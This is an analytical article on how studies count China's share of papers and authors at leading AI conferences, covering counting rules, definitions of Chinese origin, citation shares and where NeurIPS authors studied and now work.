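# China's Share of AI Research Papers, the Origins of Their Authors, and What Both Mean for Talent and Security Policy

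## How papers are assigned to countries and authors to origins

Researchers present their work on artificial intelligence (AI) mainly in short papers at yearly conferences. A few countries, above all China and the United States, produce most of the papers at the leading conferences. Chinese names are common in the author lists of papers from American universities and companies as well as those from China. Governments and commentators treat these facts as evidence of who is ahead in AI, and cite them in arguments about student visas, recruiting scientists and protecting research from foreign states.

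"Chinese research" can mean work from institutions in China, work by people who studied in China, work by Chinese citizens wherever they live, or work by people of Chinese descent. These definitions give quite different numbers. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), Damien Ma and Binyi Yang found that 57 percent of the authors they sampled from one leading conference in 2025 had earned their first university degree in China, while 41 percent of the sample worked there. Either figure could be reported as China's share of AI talent.

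People do confuse where researchers work with where they earned their first degrees. In the summer of 2026, two charts circulated widely on the Chinese internet. One showed China passing the United States as the place where top AI researchers work, and the other showed that 47 percent of top AI researchers had first degrees from Chinese universities. Many readers concluded that Chinese AI had overtaken American AI in every area. The commentator Xi Chunying pointed out in *中国AI真的超过美国了吗？* ("Has Chinese AI really overtaken America's?", 2026), published on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), that the first chart counts only the workplaces of first authors at a single conference, and that many of the people in the second chart no longer work in China.

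### Conference papers and first authors

Unlike most sciences, machine learning (the branch of AI in which computers learn from data) relies on conferences rather than journals to publish important results, because conferences decide on papers within months. The three most prestigious general conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations).

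A conference paper is a finished piece of research, despite its length. The handbook of NeurIPS (2026) allows nine pages of main text, plus references and appendices, and requires authors to remove their names before review. Reviewing is "double-blind", meaning that authors and reviewers do not know each other's identity. In practice the blindfold slips, since NeurIPS lets authors post versions with their names on them elsewhere online. Reviewers score each submission, area chairs weigh the reviews, and senior area chairs and programme chairs oversee the decisions. For the 2025 meeting, NeurIPS (2025) listed 21,921 technical reviewers, 1,985 area chairs and 240 senior area chairs. The main track received 21,575 valid submissions and accepted 5,290 of them, or 24.52 percent, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). (Ma and Yang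 give a larger total for the same year, 5,823 papers with 25,677 authors, presumably because they include the conference's smaller tracks.)

Most accepted papers become posters, which their authors stand beside and explain. Far fewer become talks, called oral presentations, and some studies treat their authors as the top tier of an already elite group. NeurIPS 2022 had 190 orals from 10,411 submissions, about 2 percent.

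Studies of national research strength use these conferences because the papers are public and name every author's institution, and because the selection process changes little from year to year. The think tank MacroPolo, which closed in 2025, built its Global AI Talent Tracker on NeurIPS, and Ma and Yang have continued the series. *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* explains that MacroPolo chose the conference because it is selective and concentrates on neural networks and deep learning, where much of the recent progress has come from. MacroPolo also considered ranking papers by citations but decided against it because survey articles receive disproportionately many citations and groups of researchers can agree to cite one another. It noted that studies based on citations tend to give China a substantially larger share of AI research, especially when they cover very many papers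 and require few citations.

A conference sample misses people at companies that publish little, and it covers only the topics that the conference favours. These studies also count anyone named on an accepted paper as a "top AI researcher", so a student listed fourth on a poster qualifies just as the founder of a subfield does. Ma and Yang compare NeurIPS authors to the Navy SEALs, which overstates how selective the group is, since it included more than 25,000 people in one year.

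In machine learning, the first author listed is usually the person who did most of the work, often a doctoral student, and the last is usually the senior researcher who supervised it. This custom has many exceptions. Theoretical papers often list authors alphabetically, and large teams mark several people as equal contributors. Clarivate's *Our Recommendations*, guidance for users of its publication data, describes as erroneous the general assumption that the first-listed author bears the most responsibility, and gives economics, high-energy physics and mathematics as fields with alphabetical lists. At NeurIPS, authors decide the order themselves and can change it after the abstract deadline, although they can no longer add or remove names.

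### How a paper gets a country

A paper's country comes from its authors' affiliations, the universities, companies or institutes they name on it. Software has to sort these when there are thousands of papers. *War in the Abstract* (2026), a study of military language in scientific writing, had about 29.5 million different affiliation texts to sort. Its rules match country names in several languages and scripts, then American state abbreviations, then Chinese provinces and large cities, and finally institutions with only one possible location, such as INSERM in France. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2025), which draws its sample from ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR, leaves out affiliations that cannot be matched to a country and calculates each group's share from the rest.

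A researcher in a company's foreign office can be assigned to the country of the office or the country of the company's headquarters. MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019) used the headquarters, so it counted researchers at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory as working for an American institution. MacroPolo recorded both countries in its later Talent Tracker, where a researcher in an American office of the Chinese company Tencent has the United States as current country and China as headquarters country.

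The source of an author's affiliation also matters. AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) took affiliations from the papers, whereas AI World's earlier analysis of NeurIPS 2025 took them from authors' profiles on OpenReview, the website that handles submissions. Authors have to keep those profiles up to date, so someone who did the work in Beijing and then moved to California could be listed under China on the paper and under the United States on OpenReview.

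Once every author has a country, there are several ways to divide the credit for a paper with, for example, three authors in Beijing, one in California and one in Zurich.

| Counting rule | China | United States | Switzerland | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Fractional counting by author | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Fractional counting by affiliation, if the Beijing authors share one university | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
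| First-author counting, if the first author is in Beijing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First-author counting, if the first author is in Zurich | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Full counting gives a whole paper to every country that appears on it. *War in the Abstract* follows this rule. A paper with authors in three countries is counted three times, so the countries' percentages add up to more than 100. Fractional counting divides each paper among countries, usually by author. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) gives the example of a paper by four authors in the United States, one in China and one in France. The United States gets four sixths of the paper, and China and France get one sixth each. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI* divides by affiliation instead. Under that rule, if a paper has three authors in Beijing and two affiliations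 outside China, China gets a third of the paper if the three work at the same university, and three fifths if they work at three different ones.

China's credit for the same paper can therefore range from zero to one. It also changes if one of the Beijing authors has a second post in California. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) splits such an author's share between the affiliations, which would leave China with 0.5 and raise the United States to 0.3. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) counts the author fully in both countries, so China would keep its 0.6, the United States would rise to 0.4, and the total would be 1.2 papers. MacroPolo uses the email address on the paper to assign the author to one country.

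The counting rule can change which country ranks higher. In research on bias in AI systems, *Whose fairness?* (2026) found British authors on 79 papers and Chinese authors on 60. Counting by first author puts China ahead, with 51 papers to the United Kingdom's 47. This is probably because British researchers more often join papers led by someone in another country, which full counting credits to the United Kingdom and first-author counting does not.

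Some studies count people instead of papers. The same bias research involved 241 authors in China and 183 in the United Kingdom, about four per paper against a little over two, so a headcount favours China more strongly than either count of papers. For example, suppose a lone author in California writes a second paper in addition to the Beijing, California and Zurich one. Under fractional counting, China then has 0.6 of a paper out of two, or 30 percent, but it has three of the six authors, or 50 percent. Ma and Yang's 41 percent is a share of authors, so quoting it as a share of papers would be a mistake.

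Each of these rules suits a different purpose. Full counting gives the number of papers with at least one author in China. Fractional counting estimates China's share of total output. First-author counting is the best available guide to where projects were led, if the field lists authors by contribution.

Measuring how much a few countries dominate requires shares that add up to 1, which rules out raw full counts. The concentration index, or Herfindahl index, is the sum of all countries' squared shares. It equals 1 when one country produces every paper and is close to 0 when very many countries produce equal numbers. If three countries produce 50, 30 and 20 percent of the papers, the index is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38.

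### Four meanings of "Chinese researcher"

The simplest definition counts anyone at an institution in China as a Chinese researcher. It dominates large studies because every paper lists affiliations. It suits questions about what Chinese universities and companies produce, and about habits that depend on a researcher's surroundings. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million scientific articles for the AI models researchers had used. In papers that relied on a single family of models, researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open-weight one, meaning a model whose trained parameters anyone can download. Access, cost and language all affect this choice, and all vary with where a person works. But an affiliation does not show where a researcher grew up or trained.

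Most studies use an author's first university degree to assign their origin. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, call it "a rough proxy for country of origin". Papers do not list their authors' degrees, so researchers have to look them up. For its 2022 edition, MacroPolo drew 186 papers at random and searched LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources for all 867 authors. This sample gave a margin of error of 7 percentage points for the whole conference and a wider one for any subgroup. Ma and Yang used AI tools to cover more than 10,000 authors, about 40 percent of the total for 2025.

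The proxy leaves out people who left China before university and includes foreigners who went there to study. In its 2019 study, MacroPolo tried to correct the first error by using the location of a person's high school when it could find one. When it could not, it counted Chinese-born people with American first degrees as American. MacroPolo also had to drop some authors with Chinese surnames at Chinese institutions because it could not find where they had studied, which probably lowered the Chinese share a little.

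Ma and Yang call people with a first degree from China "Chinese-origin". "Chinese-educated" is more exact, since anyone checking has verified only the degree. Combining first degree with workplace gives the groups that matter most for policy. Chinese-educated researchers are domestic if they work at an institution in China and part of the diaspora if they work anywhere else. Returnees are domestic researchers who studied or worked abroad before coming back. First degrees can therefore help show which countries educate the world's AI researchers and which later gain or lose them. Sources also differ on what counts as China. MacroPolo's tracker includes Hong Kong in China and lists Taiwan and Singapore separately, while *Whose fairness?* treats Hong Kong as a foreign partner of China.

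Citizenship is usually what matters in law. It determines who needs a visa, and American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). Papers do not list citizenship, and none of the studies of conference authors above records it. Governments do collect it for students. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that people without American citizenship make up nearly half of those who earn doctorates in AI-related fields in the United States. That figure covers graduates, most of whom will never appear at NeurIPS, and does not separate Chinese citizens from other foreigners. Citizenship can also change. The computer-vision researcher Gang Hua comes from Hunan and studied at Xi'an Jiaotong University before going to Northwestern University in Illinois. A study that classifies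 researchers by first degree counts him as Chinese, although he is an American citizen.

Ancestry is the loosest of the four. It is usually inferred from names, which software can classify in seconds for millions of people. Dunivin built a classifier from lists of common Chinese names and kept its results separate from institutional affiliation, so a Chinese name in Toronto and a laboratory in Shanghai count as different kinds of link to China. MacroPolo used surnames in 2019 only to find candidates. Of 3,824 authors, 1,087 had Chinese surnames, and after checking the education of a random 69 of them, MacroPolo estimated that 955 were Chinese-born. That means roughly one in eight of the authors with Chinese surnames were born elsewhere. A name is poor evidence of education and no evidence of legal status or loyalty. Ancestry does matter for one question, whether people of Chinese descent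 face suspicion because of it, but asking people how they describe themselves is a better way to study that than guessing from a list of names.

### The definitions applied to real careers

Kaiming He is one of the most cited scientists alive. According to 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), a Chinese news report on Ma's *Washington Post* article, he studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, earned his doctorate in Hong Kong and then joined Microsoft's Beijing laboratory. There he and his colleagues wrote the paper on ResNet, a design that made it possible to train far deeper neural networks. It is the most cited paper of this century by the journal *Nature*'s count. He moved to Facebook's AI laboratory in 2016 and is now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with a part-time post at Google DeepMind.

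Classification by first degree makes Kaiming He Chinese throughout his career. Classification by workplace makes him Chinese until 2016 and American since. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition," his best-known paper, came out of Microsoft's Beijing office, so a study that goes by location credits it to China. MacroPolo's 2019 rule would credit it to the United States because Microsoft's headquarters are there. A claim that the most influential work in modern AI is Chinese, or that it is American, can depend entirely on which rule a study uses.

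Fei-Fei Li grew up in Sichuan and studied at Princeton, according to 凤凰网, and later co-founded the company World Labs. She counts as American by first degree, which she earned at Princeton, and also by workplace. Only birthplace or ancestry would connect her with China, so first degree, the most common measure of "Chinese origin", misses one of the best-known Chinese-born people in the field.

Yang Zhilin finished his first degree at Tsinghua in 2015 and then earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, where Sheehan and Zhuang report that he was the lead author of several widely cited papers. First-author counting assigns those papers to the United States. In 2023 he returned to China and founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, so he is classed as a returnee. Anything he publishes from there counts for China, although he did much of his training in the United States.

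The same difficulties arise for a larger number of less famous researchers. The table gives typical cases, on the assumption that each person earned a first degree in their home country.

| Researcher | Works in China | First degree in China | Chinese citizen | Chinese ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American-born, Chinese surname, at a US university | No | No | No | Yes |
| Singaporean of Chinese descent, in Singapore | No | No | No | Yes |
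| Taiwanese, at a university in Taipei | No, in most studies | No, in most studies | Contested | Yes |
| European professor in Shenzhen | Yes | No | No | No |

A study that relies on surnames alone would call the first three Chinese and miss the professor in Shenzhen, whose papers are the only ones in the table that institutions in China can claim. A Chinese surname is almost the only tie the American and the Singaporean have to China, and the American needs no visa to work in the United States.

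Authors from Taiwan are hard to classify because the government in Beijing regards people there as Chinese nationals, while Taiwan has its own government and passports. Names and records do not always settle the question. H. T. Kung, a Taiwanese computer scientist at Harvard, was born in Shanghai and earned a first degree from National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan. Software that matches names loosely could easily confuse that university with Tsinghua in Beijing, which has the same name in Chinese. Kung would count as Chinese by birthplace but not by first degree, provided the university is identified correctly.

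Some researchers hold posts in two countries. The mathematical physicist Yang-Hui He took his first degree at Princeton and holds positions in London and Oxford as well as a chair at Nankai University in Tianjin. If he lists both London and Nankai on a solo paper, China gets one paper under full counting, or half a paper if the study splits his share between the two. Under MacroPolo's rule, China gets the whole paper or none of it, depending on which email address he gives.

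## How much AI research comes from institutions in China

The most quoted figures for AI research as a whole come from the AI Index, a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the latest edition, covers English-language publications in OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly work. Software picked out about 258,000 AI publications from 2024, in obscure journals as well as at leading conferences. China had 17.8 percent of them, Europe 11.1 percent, India 7.6 percent and the United States 7.3 percent. (A figure of 23.2 percent for China also circulates, but it is not the chapter's figure for 2024.)

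These shares look low because another 39.3 percent of the total has no known country. Matching affiliations to institutions can be hard. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* reports that the University of British Columbia alone appears in almost 200,000 versions, including translations and typing errors. If the unknown papers are spread among countries in the same way as the rest, China's share is about 29 percent, Europe's is 18 percent, and India and the United States have about 12 percent each. But the unknown papers may well be spread differently. The American share fell by 3 percentage points in the same year that the unknown share jumped, so part of the fall could be due to missing data.

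The AI Index uses full counting, but its shares add up to 100%, so they must be shares of all the credits given to countries. It leaves out papers in Chinese, which makes China's share smaller than in a count that includes every language.

Universities produce most AI research in both China and the United States. Among papers with known affiliations, government institutions account for about 25 percent of China's output and companies for 18 percent. In the United States, companies account for about 24 percent.

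### Citations

China's lead is narrower in citations. Its publications received 20.6 percent of all AI citations in 2024, compared with 19.5 percent for Europe and 12.6 percent for the United States. Dividing each region's citation share by its publication share suggests the average Chinese paper received about two thirds as many citations as the average American or European one. The comparison is rough because the papers with no known country could change it.

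The choice of topics may also affect citations. *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, describes a study by the Sino-Singapore AI Association and Singapore Management University of 118,000 papers. Research from mainland China was the most concentrated on popular topics, while American research covered a wider range. A paper on a popular topic has more readers who might cite it, but it also competes with more papers.

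Critics of citation figures often object that researchers cite themselves, their friends and their compatriots too much. Stanford HAI found a strong home bias in citations between AI patents, with most citations in every country going to domestic patents. American filings frequently cite Chinese patents, but Chinese filings cite American patents far less often. Patents and papers have different citation customs, so this is only indirect evidence about papers.

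The usual reply is that every country has this bias, so it cancels out. It does not quite. Suppose a country writes 30 percent of all papers, and would receive 20 percent of citations if nobody favoured their own country. Now suppose that authors everywhere reserve 40 percent of their references for papers from home. If all papers have equally long reference lists, the country's share of citations becomes

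0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 20 = 24 percent.

If researchers in every country favour their compatriots' papers equally when citing, each country's share of citations therefore moves closer to its share of papers. This helps countries that publish many papers but get relatively little attention abroad, at the expense of those that publish fewer but get more. China gets fewer citations per paper than the United States, which suggests that the effect favours China. If Chinese researchers also favour their compatriots more than American researchers do, China's advantage is larger.

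### The 100 most-cited papers

Stanford HAI lists the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year from 2021 to 2024. Over that period, China's count rose from 33 to 41, while the American count fell from 64 to 46. Small groups that cite one another can raise an average paper's citation count, but they would struggle to push a paper into the world's top 100.

A paper with authors in both the United States and China counts once for each country. The 46 American and 41 Chinese papers of 2024 therefore overlap by an unknown amount, and more than 13 papers may have come from elsewhere. Hong Kong is counted separately and had 15 papers that year. Some of them probably also had authors in mainland China, so adding 15 to 41 would count those papers twice.

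Joint papers also make the trend harder to interpret. The ten places that the AI Index lists, including Hong Kong, had a total of 119 credits in 2023 and 155 in 2024, although the number of papers was the same in both years. Australia's credits alone rose from 2 to 14. The table gives China's and America's counts as shares of the total for all ten.

| Year | China's papers in the top 100 | US papers in the top 100 | Credits of all ten places | China's share of credits | US share of credits |
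|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 33 | 64 | 144 | 23% | 44% |
| 2022 | 34 | 58 | 128 | 27% | 45% |
| 2023 | 34 | 50 | 119 | 29% | 42% |
| 2024 | 41 | 46 | 155 | 26% | 30% |

China gained seven papers between 2023 and 2024, but its share of the credits fell, so the gain may reflect an increase in papers with authors in several countries. The 2024 list is also the most likely to change, because its papers have had the least time to collect citations. Over the whole period, China gained a little by both measures, while the United States lost ground by both.

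### First authors at NeurIPS

Conference counts avoid citation bias because reviewers decide on a paper before it has had much time to collect citations. But these counts cover far less research. The main track of NeurIPS 2025 had about 2 percent as many papers as the AI Index counted for 2024.

In March 2026, The Economist published a count of first authors at that conference by the country where they worked. China had 2,152, about 37 percent of the total, and the United States had 1,810, about 31 percent. South Korea came next with 244, followed by Britain with 230 and Germany with 210. For the first time, more papers had first authors in China than in either the United States or Europe.

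The Economist's list has no entry for Hong Kong or Taiwan, so its Chinese total probably includes at least Hong Kong. China leads the United States by 342 papers, and Hong Kong's universities contribute many papers to these conferences. Without those papers, China's lead would be smaller and might disappear.

Other counts of NeurIPS 2025 also put China ahead. The Carnegie Endowment study found that 41 percent of the authors it sampled worked in China and 34 percent in the United States. Paper Copilot, a website that collects conference statistics, lists 12,046 authors in China and 9,058 in the United States in its *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*. It must count people once for each paper, since its totals for the eight largest countries alone add up to more than the number of individual authors at the conference. China's lead over the United States is about 20 percent in the first two studies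 and 33 percent in Paper Copilot's figures.

Praas, Balland and colleagues compared the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2024 and 2025 in a study for AI World (*The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025*, 2025). They found that China had become the largest contributor and that its contribution was growing faster than any other region's.

NeurIPS 2026 opened in Sydney on 6 December. Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, count 7,896 papers in the main track, about 49 percent more than the year before, and break them down by topic and team size. No count by country appears to have been published by the time the conference opened.

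### Did China write 44 percent of ICLR 2026?

Dmytro Lopushanskyy, a computer scientist at Seattle Children's Hospital, collected the affiliations from more than 5,000 papers accepted at ICLR 2026, and his chart of the institutions went viral that spring. The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’*, reprinted from the *South China Morning Post*, reported that mainland China accounted for about 44 percent, the United States for about 32 percent and Hong Kong for 7.7 percent. Some social media users added Hong Kong to the mainland and said China had written more than half of the papers. The headline quotes an entrepreneur who, partly in jest, also added Singapore and Chinese-American researchers, which confuses where people work with their ancestry.

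The 44 percent is a share of the papers credited to the top 50 institutions, which leaves out every university and company ranked below them. This raises the share of any country whose research is concentrated in a few very large institutions. For example, if two countries each had 400 of a conference's 1,000 paper credits, but only one had most of its credits in large institutions, that country would have a larger share of the top-50 total.

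| | Credits of institutions in the top 50 | Credits of all other institutions | Share of all credits | Share of top-50 credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 350 | 50 | 40% | 58% |
| Country B | 200 | 200 | 40% | 33% |
| All others | 50 | 150 | 20% | 8% |

The chart also gave every institution on a paper one full credit. A paper from Tsinghua, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences counted three times for China, while a paper written entirely at Stanford counted once for the United States. This matters because about six in ten AI papers involve more than one institution, according to Caixin.

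In Lopushanskyy's full dataset, mainland China had 28.1 percent of the conference and the United States 28.3 percent when counted fractionally by institution. China's share is about 16 percentage points lower than in the viral chart, and America's about 4 points lower. The chart used both a different cut-off and a different counting rule, so this comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from each.

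The fractional figures are also inexact, because Lopushanskyy took the affiliations from the papers and some authors had written only something like "Department of Computer Science". Sallan (2026), in *Countries Contributing to ICLR 2025*, points out that many affiliations were therefore categorized as "Other". If some of those authors work in China or the United States, those countries' shares are too low. The gap between the two countries is 0.2 percentage points, or about 11 papers, so a few corrections could change which country is ahead.

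Sallan tried to avoid the problem by using Scopus, a commercial database with tidier records, and found that the United States had the most papers at ICLR 2025, with China second. But the sample had only 504 papers, a small share of those at the conference.

China's lead looks much larger when authors are counted. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* lists 11,395 authors in China and 5,251 in the United States. The Chinese figure almost certainly includes Hong Kong, which has no entry among the leading countries even though two of its universities are among the eight largest affiliations. Counting authors also gives more weight to large teams. Gaps in the data may also enlarge the lead. The American total is 42 percent lower than in Paper Copilot's data for NeurIPS 2025, although the two conferences accepted about the same number of papers and took place less than five months apart.

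The safest reading is that mainland China and the United States contributed similar amounts to ICLR 2026 when each paper counts once, and that China had many more authors. Tsinghua ranked first both in the full count, with 332 papers, and by first author, with 174.

### Posters and orals

Oral presentations are a more selective sample than accepted papers as a whole. At ICLR 2026, 223 papers were orals, about 4 percent of the total, and 5,120 were posters. AI World found that Chinese institutions made up about 40 percent of the affiliations on posters and 30 percent of those on orals. American institutions made up about 30 percent on posters and 40 percent on orals.

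BestHub's *Tsinghua Tops ICLR 2026* gives the numbers of "oral papers" behind the oral shares: 222 for American institutions, 158 for Chinese institutions, 85 for European ones and 84 for the rest of the world. These add up to 549, but the conference had only 223 orals, so the figures must count each oral once for every institution with an author on it. An oral with authors from four American universities would add four to the American total.

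If the organisers had chosen the orals at random from all accepted papers, China's share of orals would usually have been within about 7 percentage points of its share of posters. The 10-point gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. It suggests that reviewers and area chairs thought more highly of the average American paper, although they may have judged papers from famous laboratories more leniently when they could find out who wrote them.

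Tsinghua, China's leading university, had 19 orals in BestHub's figures, and Microsoft, the most successful American institution, had 15. Tsinghua's orals made up 5.7 percent of its 331 papers, which is above the conference average, so China's lower overall share must come from its many other institutions, whose papers became orals less often.

AI World reports a similar pattern at NeurIPS 2025, but any change in a country's share between the two conferences could reflect a change in method. For NeurIPS, AI World switched from OpenReview profiles to the affiliations printed on the papers, which it considers more robust. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) explains that the NeurIPS analysis counted every active affiliation on a paper, so a researcher with posts at a university and a company could count toward both.

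Conferences award too few prizes to show how much of the best AI research comes from institutions in China. At ICLR 2026, two of the three papers honoured in the outstanding paper awards came from American institutions and the third from a European collaboration. The three best papers at NeurIPS 2025 had lead researchers from the Qwen AI team at the Chinese company Alibaba, from Princeton and from the University of Washington.

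### Incentives to publish

Some of China's output may reflect rewards for publishing. Chinese universities long paid cash bonuses for papers in international journals, until the government told them to stop in 2020. For conference papers, promotion is the more important reward. The Economist notes that scientists in China often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and so may have stronger reasons than researchers elsewhere to present at NeurIPS. The China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional association, sorts conferences into classes A, B and C, and MyHuiban's *NeurIPS 2026* lists NeurIPS as class A.

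An incentive to submit more papers can increase a group's share of a conference, although reviewers are supposed to apply the same standard to everyone and ambitious researchers in America and Europe need publications too. Reviewing is inconsistent, so a group that submits more papers will have more accepted even if the extra ones are weaker. Suppose researchers submit 4,000 papers and 13 percent are accepted, which gives them 520. If they had submitted only their best 2,000 and 20 percent had been accepted, they would have had 400. Their share of the conference would be smaller, even though their best work would be just as good.

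The CCF recently moved the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), an older and broader meeting than the three leading conferences, from class A to class B. The change is a partial test of whether Chinese researchers mainly want points towards promotion. If they do, many should have lost interest in IJCAI. Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a report on a Chinese technology news site, says they did not, since China sent more than 4,000 submissions to the August 2026 meeting, over 60 percent of the total. Leiphone concludes that people may have overestimated the influence of the CCF's list.

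This is weak evidence that the class made little difference. Leiphone gives no figure for the previous year, and AI conferences have been growing quickly, so there might have been even more submissions without the downgrade. Leiphone also suggests that the downgrade put off people who only wanted a class A paper, so the class may have mattered.

The same conference provides better evidence that incentives matter. IJCAI introduced a 100-dollar fee for additional submissions by authors with more than one paper, and papers whose authors had no other submission rose from 25 to 40 percent of the total. If a 100-dollar fee can change how many papers people submit, promotion rules probably can too.

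IJCAI accepted 541 papers from China, or 13.3 percent of China's submissions. Austria had the highest acceptance rate, at 32.8 percent, followed by Denmark at 25.1 percent. Diego Calvanese, the programme chair, warned against reading much into this, because Austria submitted so few papers that one or two decisions could change its rate noticeably. Leiphone's breakdown by topic implies that IJCAI accepted about 990 papers in all, so China's share fell only slightly, from a little over 60 percent of submissions to about 55 percent of accepted papers.

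## Where the authors of leading papers studied and where they work

MacroPolo, The Economist and the Carnegie Endowment have each traced the careers of NeurIPS authors. All three recorded the countries where each author earned a first degree and now works, so their results can separate people who work in China from Chinese-educated people who work elsewhere.

MacroPolo's *China's AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving* (2019) roughly estimated that the number of Chinese-educated authors at NeurIPS rose from about 100 in 2009 to nearly 1,000 a decade later, when they made up about a quarter of all authors there. MacroPolo then built its Global AI Talent Tracker using NeurIPS authors from 2019 and 2022. The other two organisations studied the 2025 conference.

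| NeurIPS year | Study | Authors | First degree from China | Work in China | Work in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | MacroPolo | 675 | 29% | 11% | 59% |
| 2022 | MacroPolo | 867 | 46–47% | 27–28% | 42–46% |
| 2025 | The Economist | almost 4,000 | 51% | 37% | 32% |
| 2025 | Carnegie Endowment | 10,280 | 57% | 41% | 34% |

The 2022 row has ranges because later publications give different figures for MacroPolo's results. "Work" in this table includes study, so a student from Wuhan doing a doctorate at Stanford counts as working in the United States.

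The share of authors with American first degrees fell from 20 percent in 2019 to about 18 percent in 2022, according to WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*, a reprint of a New York Times report. It was 13 percent in 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment study.

NeurIPS grew about fourfold, from 1,428 accepted papers in 2019 to 5,823 in 2025. If the number of authors grew at least as fast as the number of papers, more than twice as many NeurIPS authors worked in the United States in 2025 as in 2019, even though the US share of authors fell by more than 20 percentage points.

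MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) describes NeurIPS authors as roughly the top 20 percent of AI research talent, apparently because the conference accepts between a fifth and a quarter of submissions. But the acceptance rate for papers doesn't show what share of researchers these authors make up, because many researchers never submit to NeurIPS, and many others submit several papers or share one with a dozen colleagues.

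### How each study traced its authors

For 2019, MacroPolo drew 175 papers at random and looked up all 675 of their authors, as it later did with its 2022 sample. It recorded each author's first degree, employer, and the highest degree they had earned or were working towards. If an author had a first degree from China and a master's from Tsinghua and was working on a doctorate at Stanford, MacroPolo listed China as the country of origin and the United States as the country of graduate study.

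MacroPolo's methodology does not explain how it treated authors whose education it could not find. For 2019, Sheehan and Zhuang report that 59 percent of the 675 authors worked at American institutions and that 27 percent of those had Chinese first degrees. That would be about 107 people, but the dataset contained exactly 100 in that group. Rounding cannot explain the whole difference, so MacroPolo may have calculated the percentages only from authors whose careers it could trace.

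MacroPolo also looked up all 955 authors whose papers were presented orally at the 2022 conference, so these results have no sampling error. *Study Finds US Remains a Magnet for World's Best and Brightest* (2024), a summary by MacroPolo's parent organisation, the Paulson Institute, says the United States was "far and away the leading destination" for this smaller group.

The Economist examined 600 papers from NeurIPS 2025, which had almost 4,000 authors. Nine of the ten universities where the most authors had earned their first degrees were Chinese. Tsinghua accounted for 4 percent of all authors, compared with 1 percent for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the most common American university. Only about one in thirteen of the Chinese-educated authors came from Tsinghua. In 2019, MacroPolo had noted that researchers were increasingly coming from places such as Nanjing, Wuhan and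 Dalian, as well as from Tsinghua and Peking University.

*China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that Ma and Yang took the data for the Carnegie Endowment's study from the career histories that researchers enter on OpenReview, and that people checked the output of the AI tools. The study covers the authors with full histories, from first degree to current employer, and *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (凤凰网, 2026) puts their number at 10,280. Its headline rounds the study's 57 percent with Chinese first degrees up to "nearly 60 percent."

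Ma and Yang also ranked institutions. Peking University came first, Tsinghua second and South Korea's KAIST third. Google, which led in 2022, was no longer first. The National University of Singapore rose from 25th to 13th, and Nanyang Technological University, also in Singapore, rose from 29th to 16th. ETH Zurich and Oxford dropped out of the top group.

### Why studies of the same conference disagree

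The two studies of NeurIPS 2025 report fairly similar figures for where authors work, differing by 4 percentage points for China and 2 points for the United States. The gap is larger for education, with 51 percent of authors in one study and 57 percent in the other holding first degrees from China.

Chance could explain the smaller gaps. MacroPolo's 7-point margin of error is about what the standard formula gives for 186 independent observations, while 867 would give about 3 points. MacroPolo therefore seems to have based the margin on its 186 papers rather than its 867 authors. This is sensible because co-authors often work in the same laboratory and come from the same country, so ten authors of one paper provide less information than ten authors of different papers. The same formula gives a margin of about 4 points for The Economist's 600 papers, assuming that they were a random sample.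 That covers the differences in workplace but not the 6-point difference in education.

Carnegie's study covers 40 percent of all authors, so it has almost no sampling error in the usual sense. But the sample isn't random, because it includes only authors who had filled in their whole career on OpenReview, and they may differ from the rest. Doctoral students are likely to list a recent first degree, while professors may list nothing before their doctorate or first job. The sample may therefore include too many younger authors. If younger authors are also more likely to have studied in China, Carnegie's 57 percent is too high for the conference as a whole.

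The bias would not have to be large. If 57 percent of the authors in Carnegie's sample and 47 percent of the others had Chinese first degrees, the share for all authors would be

0.4 × 57 + 0.6 × 47 = 51 percent,

exactly The Economist's figure.

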